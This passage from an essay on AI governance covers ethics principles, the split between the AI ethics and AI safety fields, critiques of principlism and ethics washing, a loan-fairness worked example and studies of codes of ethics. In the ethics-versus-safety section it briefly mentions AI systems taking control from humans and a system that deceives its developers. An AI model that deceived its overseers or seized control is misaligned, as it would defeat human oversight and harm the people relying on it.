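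Dafoe expected international cooperation to begin with norms, proceed to weak treaties between a few states, and end in institutions. He thought states would cooperate more easily if they agreed on what compliance meant and could check it quickly and publicly, but both were difficult with AI. Still, if governments came to believe that an unrestricted race might destroy them, they could have a stronger interest in an agreement than they had with other technologies.

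Researchers still argue for early agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate. The scenario relies partly on AI systems that help the two countries bind themselves to their promises. No such tools were available in 2017, which is a reason to regard that year's principles as preparation for an agreement rather than a substitute for one.

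### Principles as evidence of what governments will do

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought outsiders could use principles to judge what an institution was likely to do. In issue 149 of his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, in June 2019, he told readers to treat the new Beijing AI Principles as "a prism via which the Chinese government will seek to regulate" parts of AI, because large policy institutions use principles to develop norms for a technology. He also noted that the text emphasised international cooperation at a time of growing tension over AI.

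Principles can be informative even if their authors don't follow them. Readers can still learn which issues the authors consider important or how they want foreigners to see them. The Beijing AI Principles called for open systems that would prevent monopolies over data and platforms. A foreign company could take this as a warning about competition policy even if it doubted that Chinese developers would follow the rest.

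Clark's inference would have been stronger for China if the government had written the principles, but they came from a research academy and its partners, without the State Council's endorsement. China's first binding rules aimed specifically at AI came in 2022 and 2023 and covered recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media. The country's internet regulator, which was not in the Beijing coalition, led that work, and the rules focused heavily on controlling what people see online. Anyone relying only on the Beijing principles would have expected different rules. The principles were better evidence of what concerned China's leading AI researchers and companies.

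### Power for Google, trust for OpenAI

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, reviewed AI alignment research in a weekly newsletter. Soon after Google dissolved its external advisory council in April 2019, he discussed an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had written that such councils seemed more about public relations than ethics. Piper wanted a board of insiders and outsiders that made specific, formal recommendations, and a public announcement of whether the company had followed them.

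Shah broadly agreed about the council, but he doubted that publicity alone would make a better one work. He thought good decisions about AI ethics required either a technical background or a long conversation with someone who had one, and that neither was possible with the public. A board might therefore fail to interest people in a real problem, or cause outrage over something harmless. He preferred a board with formal powers, such as investigations that could lead to fines, the right to sue Google, or protection for whistleblowers. He said he had no idea how feasible these were, even if Google agreed to them.

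Shah judged OpenAI differently. Piper had praised the company for its safety and policy teams, its Charter, and its handling of GPT-2, a text-writing model that it at first declined to release in full because of possible misuse. She argued that OpenAI made strange public statements that looked bad for its image, and that its internal arguments about ethics led to real decisions. Shah wrote that this was one reason he generally trusted the company to be trying to do the right thing. He also knew and trusted many people there.

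The two judgments are consistent if a principle can be evidence of good intentions. OpenAI promised in the Charter to help a competitor, which a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to do, so the promise should make a reader somewhat more confident in the people who wrote it. But this is evidence about OpenAI's staff in 2019. Several of its most safety-minded leaders left in 2020, and by 2026 the company no longer repeated the promise. The formal powers that Shah wanted at Google would have been useful at OpenAI too, because a right to investigate does not depend on who is in charge.

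After the GPT-2 decision, the Partnership on AI held a dinner with OpenAI and other researchers to discuss when to withhold research. They did not agree on the rules for reviewing publications, but they agreed that everyone should follow the same ones. Shah endorsed this, since a laboratory gains little by withholding a dangerous result if another publishes the details a few weeks later. He thought getting the whole field to change its habits would be extremely hard, but perhaps feasible for the largest organisations.

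### A rule that nobody knew how to write

Even a board that can fine companies needs a standard to judge them by, and Shah explained why safety researchers could not yet supply one for the danger that worried them most. Regulators can require a carmaker to crash a car into a wall and show that the airbags open. If AI alignment is very hard and humanity gets only one chance at it, nobody can run the equivalent test, because the first failure might be catastrophic. Regulators would then need rules that guaranteed a superintelligent system was safe before anyone had seen one fail.

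Shah distinguished requirements for direct evidence of safety, such as a crash test, from requirements for evidence that a manufacturer has thought about safety, such as five person-years of analysis by qualified specialists. He thought the first kind would be particularly hard to write if there is only one chance, but that governments could impose the second kind in any scenario. He was inclined to expect that developers would gain plenty of experience with non-catastrophic failures, which could eventually lead to clear and useful rules, though he did not yet know what those rules should be.

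Dafoe's agenda shows how much the cost of keeping a simple promise of safety depended on unanswered technical questions. He set out a range of views on how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe:

| View of the problem | Cost of safety, compared with the cost of developing the system |
| --- | --- |
| Easy | 1–10% |
| Medium | 10–100% |
| Hard or nearly impossible | More than 100%, perhaps much more |

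A laboratory that spent $1 billion on a system would have to spend as little as $10 million more on safety if the problem was easy, and more than $1 billion more if it was hard. Laboratories could all sincerely endorse the principle that AI should be safe while expecting very different costs. A principle and some public pressure might be enough to make companies pay for safety if it was cheap, but if it more than doubled the cost of a system, a company that paid would probably fall behind one that did not. Dafoe therefore listed as open questions whether developers could agree on a common safety policy and whether anyone could verify compliance.

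Greene defended the looseness of the Asilomar principle on safety, which asks developers to make systems verifiably safe. He observed that "verifiably" might mean a mathematical proof, which could be impossible, or only some evidence that a good outcome was likely, which might not be enough where a small risk is catastrophic. He thought good principles should leave such questions open and point to what people need to balance. This is reasonable advice for a conscientious engineer, but it gives a regulator no way to deal with a careless one.

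### How far safety concerns entered the documents

The safety community influenced the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* through its committee on the safety and beneficence of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, led by Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. The committee warned that developers might find it difficult to add safety to highly capable systems afterwards, and recommended Bostrom's common good principle. His wording had entered both the Asilomar list and the IEEE draft within three years of his book. The IEEE's 2019 edition, however, had no separate chapter on the committee's subject.

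The Beijing principles are the more surprising case, since they came from outside the Western institutions that had promoted the idea. Under the heading of long-term planning, they encourage research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". The clause sets no budget and assigns the work to no one, so a Chinese laboratory could endorse it without employing any safety researchers, but it does treat the risks as a proper subject for research. The European Commission's expert group, which included Jaan Tallinn, had published its final guidelines the month before, with similar concerns confined to a short paragraph and a footnote.

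Most of these passages were calls for research or statements of a goal, which is what Flynn's argument would have supported. None specified when a developer should stop.

### The quarrel with AI ethics

The dispute in Brussels was part of a wider division between researchers who study present harms and those who study long-term risks. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. People in AI ethics tend to work on problems with existing systems, such as bias, privacy and misinformation, while people in AI safety concentrate on what happens if AI becomes powerful enough to take control from humans. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI for a year in 2022 to work on safety, said that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but then learned that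 the communities "despise each other".

Researchers who studied AI's present harms and those who worked on long-term safety both wanted AI to benefit society, but they competed for attention and money. If long-term risks were speculative, money spent on them could have helped people whom biased systems were already denying loans. If the risks were real, a field that ignored them might fix biased lending and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. The two groups also formed separate institutions early. In 2018 researchers on present harms gained two academic conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, while safety researchers relied more on laboratories, blogs and private documents.

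Several people tried to bridge the division. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, stressed the continuities between near-term and long-term concerns. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that many near-term security problems, such as autonomous weapons and AI-assisted hacking, looked like "lite" versions of later ones, and that solving them might provide a foundation for dealing with worse problems. Brundage told Wiblin that he tried to work on problems with different time horizons, but he allowed that future risks might differ in kind from present ones. That difference would matter because a method that reduces bias in loan decisions may not help with a system that deceives its developers.

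At Asilomar, Dan Weld had raised the empirical question of whether attention to one set of problems reduces attention to the other, but he gave no evidence. Häggström points out that if total attention is fixed, every gain for safety is a loss for ethics, but that concern about catastrophe could also increase the total. He cites two preliminary studies. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023, after two open letters on extreme risks were widely publicized. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had read about AI safety concerns showed more support for work on present harms. Neither study settles the question, and the release of GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 could explain the first result. Häggström also finds that calls for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he says he is mostly on the safety side himself.

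Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured the division in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* by comparing the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from the two conferences founded in 2018, and the safety papers came from an earlier survey and the publications of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Ethics papers were most often about discrimination and exclusion, while safety papers were most often about badly specified or badly tested systems. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their studies, which safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers more often inspected the inner workings of neural networks.

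They also found shared problems, including opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, deliberate misuse and weak governance. Researchers in the two fields often wanted the same thing for different reasons. Ethics researchers tended to want explanations so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers tended to want them to prevent the failure. Both groups could welcome a company's principle of "transparency" but understand the promise differently.

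Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested whether AI safety and AI ethics research were converging by using software to represent the meaning of each abstract as a list of numbers, then comparing the lists year by year. The two sets of abstracts became more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics. Part of the recent change may come from AI writing tools that make scientific prose more uniform. The study also left out blog posts, where Flynn and Shah had published their views, so it is better evidence about research topics than about arguments over principles.

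AI safety and AI ethics researchers remain more divided in whom they work with than in what they study. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps, so a few people changing jobs could cut much of the contact. But Roytburg and Miller sorted researchers by counting safety and ethics keywords, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. This suggests that many researchers were already writing about both sets of problems, usually without a co-author from the other camp.

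## Why do critics say principles fail to change practice, and what do the tests show?

The most systematic argument that principles fail came from AI ethics, not AI safety. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that companies and governments had borrowed a method from medicine without the institutions that make it work there. He accepted that shared principles help people discuss the same issues, but doubted that they would change what developers build.

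The method is principlism, reasoning about cases from a few general principles that people must specify and balance. The standard principles in medicine are respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, the doctor has to weigh doing good against respecting her choice, and in practice the hospital has a policy on when a refusal is valid. The European Commission's expert group based its guidelines on a very similar list: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability.

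Mittelstadt named four things that medicine has and AI development lacks: common aims backed by duties to patients, a professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. He wrote before any major jurisdiction had a general law on AI, so each claim needs checking against laws enacted since 2024.

### Whose interests come first

Doctors and patients may disagree about treatment, but both want the patient to be well. Doctors also have a legal fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests ahead of their own. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. When a bank buys software to screen loan applicants, the developer's customer is the bank, and both companies answer to shareholders. Parties who want different things then compete over how to balance the principles, and the applicants usually have no say.

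Mittelstadt anticipated the objection that hospitals have budgets to balance and that private companies develop many treatments. He answered that medical institutions, public or private, work under strict rules that stop profit from overriding patients' welfare. This answer weakens his premise a little, because if rules protect a private hospital's patients, the rules matter more than whether its owners share the patients' aims.

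He also wrote that the principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to a legal framework that gave developers clear duties of this kind towards users. The EU's AI Act goes about halfway, because several of its requirements came from the expert group's guidelines. None of them makes a developer a fiduciary, though, so this premise still holds. Like a carmaker, the provider of a high-risk system must control the risks to people's health, safety and rights, but beyond that it may put its shareholders first. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors who neglect the company's public purpose.

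Mittelstadt took some hope from the protests at Google. But he thought it unacceptable that people's privacy and autonomy should depend on employees' convictions or on a company's fear of bad publicity, which lasts only as long as the public remembers. Employees who speak up also tend to suffer for it, though new laws have reduced that risk. California's SB 53 protects some employees of the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks, and the AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

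### Codes that followed scandals

Medicine's norms grew over centuries, often in response to failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, on research with human subjects. In 1972 Americans learned that government researchers had for decades left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without proper treatment for syphilis to study the disease. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report of 1978, a statement of principles for research on people. The textbook that made the four principles famous came out a year later.

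The order of these events supports Mittelstadt more strongly than he noted. Congress legislated on American research first, and the principles then explained and extended rules that already had force. In AI, the lists of principles came first, and the EU's law followed at least five years after most of them.

AI developers have had no comparable turning point. They come from many disciplines, work in large teams across several countries, and may never see the people their systems harm. Often nobody understands the whole system, so no one can trace a failure to a single decision. The codes of ethics of the two main computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM (the Association for Computing Machinery), are short and theoretical compared with the American Medical Association's, which gives detailed opinions on particular practices. The premise holds for now, but the AI Act could change that.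 It will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and those reports could in time bring about a turning point for developers, as the medical scandals did for doctors.

Defenders of principlism reply that this is a reason to have principles. A list that a profession repeats, teaches and argues about can change what its members regard as normal. Doctors once assumed that they knew best, but those who have come to believe in patients' autonomy check that a patient understands an operation instead of only getting the consent form signed. Developers who have learned to value speed and scale may start looking for different solutions once their colleagues ask whether a system is fair or explicable. Rules also work better when the people who must follow them believe in their purpose.

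The mechanism is plausible, and it explains how a vague principle could be useful without telling anyone what to do. But the medical example is weak evidence for it. American courts were requiring informed consent before the four principles appeared in a textbook, and hospitals set up ethics committees over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the principles contributed. Defenders of this view also concede that posting a list of principles changes little and that explicit regulation is necessary. They therefore agree with Mittelstadt that governments should regulate, but disagree with him about whether principles add anything once regulation is in place.

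### What "be fair" requires of a bank

Doctors rarely reason from principles at the bedside. Licensing boards, ethics committees, hospital policies and precedents have already translated the principles into rules about particular situations. AI development had no proven methods for this translation in 2019. Mittelstadt pointed out that agreement on a principle does not guarantee agreement on the rules derived from it, because each step requires a new moral decision with its own justification.

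He thought the problem was worst for words like "fairness" and "dignity", which philosophers call essentially contested concepts because reasonable people disagree about their correct meaning. These disagreements stay hidden until someone has to build a system that applies the concepts.

Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, to predict which loan applicants would default, and refuses everyone it flags. Two groups of 1,000 people apply. In the first group 500 would default, a base rate of 50%, and in the second 200 would, a base rate of 20%. The classifier does equally well on both groups by two common measures. It flags 80% of the people who would default, and its precision, the share of flagged people who would default, is also 80%.

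In the first group, the classifier catches 400 of the 500 future defaulters. Those 400 are 80% of the people it flags, so it flags 500 in all, and the other 100 would have repaid. The bank therefore wrongly refuses 20% of the group's 500 reliable applicants. In the second group, the classifier catches 160 of the 200 future defaulters and flags 200 people, so the bank wrongly refuses 40, or 5% of the group's 800 reliable applicants. A reliable applicant in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly refused as one in the second.

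Nobody can fix this by trying harder to treat the groups alike, because the result follows from arithmetic. If *b* is the base rate, *p* the precision and *r* the share of true cases that the classifier catches, then

false-positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p* × *r*.

If *p* and *r* are the same in both groups, only the base rate can make a difference, and it must do so unless the classifier has perfect precision and never flags a reliable applicant.

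The bank can equalise wrongful refusals if it gives up equality somewhere else. The table shows two ways to do this, listing the first group's figure before the second's.

| What the bank does | Defaulters it refuses | Refusals that are correct | Reliable applicants it refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everyone flagged | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 20% and 5% |
| Also refuses 120 more reliable people in the second group | 80% and 80% | 80% and 50% | 20% and 20% |
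| Lends to three-quarters of the people flagged in the first group, picked at random | 20% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 5% and 5% |

The principle "be fair" isn't enough for a banker to choose among the three policies. A conscientious banker could defend the first because a refusal means the same thing in both groups. The second gives reliable people in both groups the same risk of refusal, but it harms 120 of them and helps nobody. The third also equalises that risk, but it lends to 300 more people who will default, which costs the bank money and may ruin the borrowers.

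The dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, was of this kind. ProPublica objected that the software wrongly labeled black and white defendants high-risk at different rates. The software's maker answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right because the two groups had different reoffending rates in the data.

Defenders of guidelines accept the arithmetic but do not think it makes guidelines useless. They argue that when people dispute what a word means, a guideline can use the most demanding meaning, so that a system that satisfies it also satisfies the others. This may work for privacy, but it cannot work for fairness in the bank's case, because no policy open to the bank satisfies every meaning at once. They also make a better suggestion, that a guideline can require developers to choose a measure of fairness,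 test the system against it, and publish both the choice and the reasons. Applicants would at least know which policy the bank had adopted, though they might still have nowhere else to borrow if every bank adopted the same one.

The AI Act classifies software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank's supplier will have to examine its data for bias, but the Act does not specify which of the bank's three policies to use. It leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, which missed their original deadline in 2025. This premise still mostly holds, although the supplier will have to document how it dealt with bias and show its records to a regulator on request.

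### Naming the conflicts

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) argued that principles are a valuable start because they condense complicated issues, give people from different fields something to agree on, and can become the basis for standards and laws. But they warned that high-level principles can look like the outcome of a debate that has not yet happened.

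Critics gave three reasons why principles fail to change practice. Different groups interpret the same words differently. Nearly everyone accepts principles such as "benefit humanity" because they commit people to almost nothing. And principles conflict when people apply them. For example, a committee of the House of Lords wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues pointed to programs that diagnose some conditions more accurately than doctors but cannot give such explanations. A hospital that followed the Lords' principle might have to give up these programs, and some patients might die as a result.

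Whittlestone and colleagues proposed that the field should identify and study these tensions, where people seem to have to give up some of one value to get more of another. Some are strict trade-offs. Others result from current technology or institutions, and research may remove them. The bank's problem has elements of both. If better data raised the classifier's precision and its catch rate to 95%, the bank would wrongly refuse 5% of reliable applicants in the first group and 1.25% in the second. Far fewer people would be wrongly refused, but reliable applicants in the first group would still be four times as likely to be refused as those in the second. Some of the difference in base rates might also result from past discrimination, for example if lenders had charged the first group more. A bank that treated everyone alike from now on would then continue the effects of that discrimination.

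A list of tensions has an advantage over a list of principles because readers can ask how its writers would resolve each one. Whittlestone and colleagues noted that a promise not to develop autonomous weapons is specific enough to guide action and hold people to account, but for the same reason applies to only one sector and attracts many opponents. Google's experience with its own weapons clause is consistent with both points. Their proposal to focus on tensions shows where decisions are needed, but not who should make them or what happens to a company that ignores a tension. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*, which announced a longer report by the same group, described recommendations for public engagement and more evidence about effects on disadvantaged people. These would help inform decisions but not enforce them.

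Later work gives some support to the view that principles are a first step towards specification. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) sets out a method for military AI in which an independent ethics board divides a system's life into stages, works out what each principle requires at each stage, and sets criteria for balancing the principles in a particular use. Some civilian guidelines have also become much more detailed. One set has more than 70 requirements under its principles, including advice on trade-offs. For example, accuracy may matter more than explanation in healthcare, whereas police need to be able to justify what they do.

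Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, was less impressed by this "practical turn". He thought many of the new frameworks were just longer codes. Where earlier codes had only said that privacy mattered, for example, the new ones named tools for protecting it. The extra detail made the principles less abstract but gave people no stronger reason to follow them.

### What happens to people who ignore the principles

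A doctor who harms a patient through negligence can be sued and lose the licence to practise. In 2019, developers faced almost no such penalties, apart from those under some specific rules such as data protection law. The ACM and the IEEE can expel a member who breaks their codes, but in most countries that person can go on writing software, because the work doesn't require a licence. Developers could therefore sign up to a vague code without giving anything up, and doing so could immediately improve their reputation.

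Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis that pooled many studies of workplace codes of ethics. It found that having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built the code into its culture and actively enforced it. This is probably the most useful evidence in the debate, because it covers many kinds of workplace and separates having a code from enforcing one.

Hagendorff's critique centred on the lack of enforcement. He answered "No, most often not" to the question of whether guidelines affect decisions in AI, and quoted the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared modern ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". He argued that developers get little training in ethics and have few ways to raise concerns, and that skipping ethical questions is the easiest way to ship a product quickly. He also noted that the most common principles, such as accountability,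 privacy and fairness, were those that engineers could address with a technical fix. He thought practice fell far short on others, such as diversity in the field and avoiding an AI arms race.

Hagendorff allowed for exceptions, including Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, but argued that a company may give way to its staff to protect its reputation, which is an economic motive. This makes his thesis hard to refute, since self-interest can explain both the companies that ignore their principles and the ones that follow them. The motive also matters less than he suggests, because a promise has some enforcement behind it if bad publicity makes it profitable to keep.

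Legal accountability is the premise that has changed most. The AI Act allows large fines, including for violating its outright prohibitions, which already apply, though its duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. A 2024 directive will also make it easier for people in the EU to sue over harm from faulty AI systems, because it treats software as a product under liability law. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not an unfair refusal of a loan. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

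The new laws also place responsibility on companies and products, as medical device rules do, rather than on individuals, as the rules for doctors do. Mittelstadt had suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, starting with cases such as police facial recognition, but the AI Act did not adopt this. The Act is closer to his proposal that ethics should address organisations and their business models as well as the conduct of individual professionals.

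His four premises are not equally important. Restaurants share no profession with their customers and put profit first, yet hygiene rules change what happens in their kitchens because inspectors can close them. A field with strong enough accountability can do without much of what else medicine has. Principles depend most on culture and history when nobody enforces them, as in AI from 2016 to 2019.

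In a related reply, defenders of guidelines agree that guidelines alone are toothless, but see this as a reason to add enforcement rather than abandon them. They point to the CE mark, with which manufacturers certify that their own products meet European rules. They also suggest that a company could announce in a legally binding form that it follows particular guidelines, making it liable if it did not. The AI Act has since adopted the CE mark for high-risk systems and lets most providers assess their own compliance. But the comparison also supports the critics, because authorities can punish companies that misuse the mark. Binding announcements would also depend on companies being willing to make them.

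### The charge of ethics washing

Some critics think principles are worse than useless because they help companies avoid laws. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, wrote that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation.'" His main example was a conference panel where, by his account, a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and Wagner wrote that the speaker blamed the British government for this.

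Whittlestone and colleagues used the same project, a collaboration with the Royal Free Hospital in London to detect kidney injury early, as an example of a tension between privacy and better diagnosis. Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference between them is the strongest point in Wagner's favour. A company must meet its legal duties before it balances competing values, so discussing a breach of data protection law in the language of ethics can make a duty sound negotiable.

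Wagner found the same confusion at the European Commission, which had promised ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter already binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so he asked why the Commission did not simply enforce it. The Commission had also hinted at stricter regulation later without saying what would trigger it. Wagner concluded that rights in AI would become enforceable only after companies had violated them often and publicly enough.

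He did not reject ethics altogether. He proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously:

- early and regular involvement of the people it affects
- independent oversight from outside
- an open procedure for reaching decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law

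Most company principles of the period would have failed on independent oversight alone.

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who lost the argument over red lines in the Commission's expert group, told the European Parliament that the group's guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" and that their concrete recommendations lacked real substance. In his op-ed, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He feared the phrase would lead people to trust machines whose makers might not deserve it. Häggström agreed that industry was using ethical debates to buy time.

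The charge makes one claim about motives and another about effects. Motives are hard to prove without internal documents, and many of the people who drafted principles were sincere. Effects are easier to examine, but the evidence is mixed. Europe produced many sets of principles and still passed the AI Act. Organisations in the United States issued more principles than those of any other country, and Congress has passed no general law on AI. But Congress has also failed to pass a general privacy law after decades of trying. Europe and the United States differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether principles delay legislation. Metzinger's claim that principles delayed laws is more plausible than the claim that they prevented them, since even a sincere consultation takes months.

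In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti worried that critics were overreacting to companies' use of the word "ethics" for their own self-regulation. The critics had begun to treat ethics and moral philosophy themselves as trivial. Her concern matters because the critics' own case depends on ethics. They can't say that a bank's policy is unjust, or that a company has dodged a duty, without relying on some view of what justice or duty requires.

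### Testing a code on developers

Much of this debate proceeded without experiments, but one study directly tested whether a code of ethics changes what software developers decide. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. The ACM, which describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions, had just revised it for the first time since 1992.

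The researchers wanted realistic dilemmas, but the people they first interviewed were reluctant to discuss their own. They turned to an online forum for programmers, sorted 82 posts tagged "ethics" into six groups, and based short scenarios on the posts. They added others from an older study of business students, tested 21 on nine graduate students, and kept 11. They favored scenarios that had divided opinion, because people do not need a code of ethics to make an easy choice.

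Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read the vignettes in random order and picked one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

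The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the vignettes. The researchers tracked how the students used the web page, and the result was the same after they excluded two who had barely looked at it.

One vignette resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. The published counts imply that 12 of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals would have written such software. Those 42 professionals included 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) and 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

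A news story seemed to matter more than the code of ethics. When the researchers asked students whether they recognised any real events, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have built the software. The researchers suggested that developers might decide better if they saw how their choices resembled notorious cases. But knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who followed such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with.

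### What one reading of a code can show

The study supports a much narrower claim than Hagendorff's summary of it, which said that the effectiveness of ethics codes "is almost zero" and that they do not change professionals' behaviour.

The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With groups of 49 and 56 people, and about 40% choosing a given answer, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more. If the code had persuaded one professional in ten not to write the cheating software, the researchers would probably have missed it. In one vignette on intellectual property, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose a particular answer, compared with 50% of those who had not, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for running 11 tests. They had good reason to do so, because at the usual 5% threshold a code that did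 nothing would still appear to have an effect in at least one test about 43% of the time. They also acknowledged that more participants might have produced significant results.

The control group had read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the study measured what the ACM code added to that statement, not the code's effect compared with no ethical prompt. It also recorded only what people said they would do in an imaginary job, where refusing had no consequences. If anything, that should have made ethical answers easier to give.

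McNamara and colleagues list several earlier experiments in other fields that found people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect. In computing, one study found that codes did little to stop employees from abusing their employers' systems.

Even a large and perfect version of the vignette experiment would show little about how codes work in institutions, because it would test only whether people decide differently after reading one. A company can also make a review against the code a condition of launching a product, or discipline people who break it. Employees can cite the code when they refuse an order, a benefit that McNamara and colleagues mention in their review of earlier research.

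According to McNamara and colleagues, engineers at Volkswagen objected to the software, but they went to management and not to the authorities. They already knew it was wrong. They would have learned nothing new from a better code, but a safe way to contact a regulator, or a manager who feared regulators, might have changed the outcome.

The null result is therefore strong evidence that publishing a code and sending it to staff does not, alone, improve decisions. It is weak evidence against enforced codes, for which the workplace meta-analysis did find an effect. A better test would assign whole teams or companies to a code with or without enforcement and then measure the products they release, but companies have little reason to volunteer.

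### What practitioners say gets in the way

Studies of working developers address the institutional question more directly, though less rigorously. *Ethics of AI* (Khan, Badshah and colleagues, 2021) reviews the academic literature on what stops people from adopting AI ethics principles. The researchers searched five digital libraries, found 811 papers, and kept 27 after screening, 19 of them from 2020. They identified 15 obstacles, mainly a lack of ethical knowledge and the vagueness of the principles.

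Khan and colleagues also describe case studies of several companies by Vakkuri's team, which focused on accountability, responsibility and transparency. The team concluded that companies were not yet putting AI ethics principles into practice. Practitioners did consider the social effects of their systems, however, and some common practices served the principles' aims even though the principles had not prompted them. Documentation, for example, supports accountability even when developers do it for engineering reasons.

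The review measures how often researchers mention an obstacle, not how often developers meet it, and papers in a young field tend to repeat one another. "Lack of ethical knowledge" also fits poorly with the other evidence. If ignorance were the main obstacle, reading the ACM code should have helped at least a little. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff cites research in which professors of ethics behaved no better than other academics. He concludes that AI ethics should cultivate character, and proposes justice, honesty, responsibility and care as the basic virtues. But he offers no test showing that virtues are easier to instil than principles, and a company that rewards speed will wear down virtuous employees too.

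Tools for applying the principles are also unevenly spread. Tidjon and Khomh found principles from 29 countries but implementations, such as software, checklists and laws, from only 14. Just ten of the 121 implementations were training courses, and they named the shortage of practical training and effective tools as the main gaps. They recommended more diverse teams and continuous ethics checks during projects. These counts do not show whether anyone uses the tools, and they miss what companies do privately.

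These findings suggest different remedies. If developers do not know what a principle means, more specific guidance should help them. If they know but lack the time or authority to act, guidance will do little, and someone has to change their deadlines, their managers' incentives or the law. The Vakkuri case studies and the Volkswagen case both suggest the second problem, since the people involved had thought about the harm their work might do. The fairness example shows that developers sometimes do lack the knowledge, because even one with every incentive to be fair would need somebody to say which kind of fairness the bank should aim for.

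## What did AI safety researchers propose instead, and why?

In 2017 Carrick Flynn reported a consensus among AI safety researchers that it was too early to propose concrete policy. By the end of 2019 he had co-written a proposal for a contract that would require AI companies to share extreme profits. Several colleagues, mostly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at OpenAI, published their own detailed plans between early 2019 and the spring of 2020.

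### Standards that other institutions could enforce

Peter Cihon, a research affiliate at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that AI researchers should work through the bodies that already write international standards, chiefly the IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Standards are formally voluntary, as principles are, but Cihon preferred them because other institutions can make them compulsory. Governments can write a standard into law or require it of their suppliers, and market pressure or trade rules can spread it further. Existing standards had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and led firms to spend significant sums on their environmental performance.

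Cihon distinguished product standards from process standards. A product standard might require an AI system to fail safely, while a process standard might require a laboratory to follow safety procedures during basic research. Process standards matter more for catastrophic risk, because a dangerous system could do harm before anyone sold it. But Cihon conceded that market forces would not spread them, because customers can refuse to buy an uncertified product but have no such influence over a laboratory's unreleased experiments.

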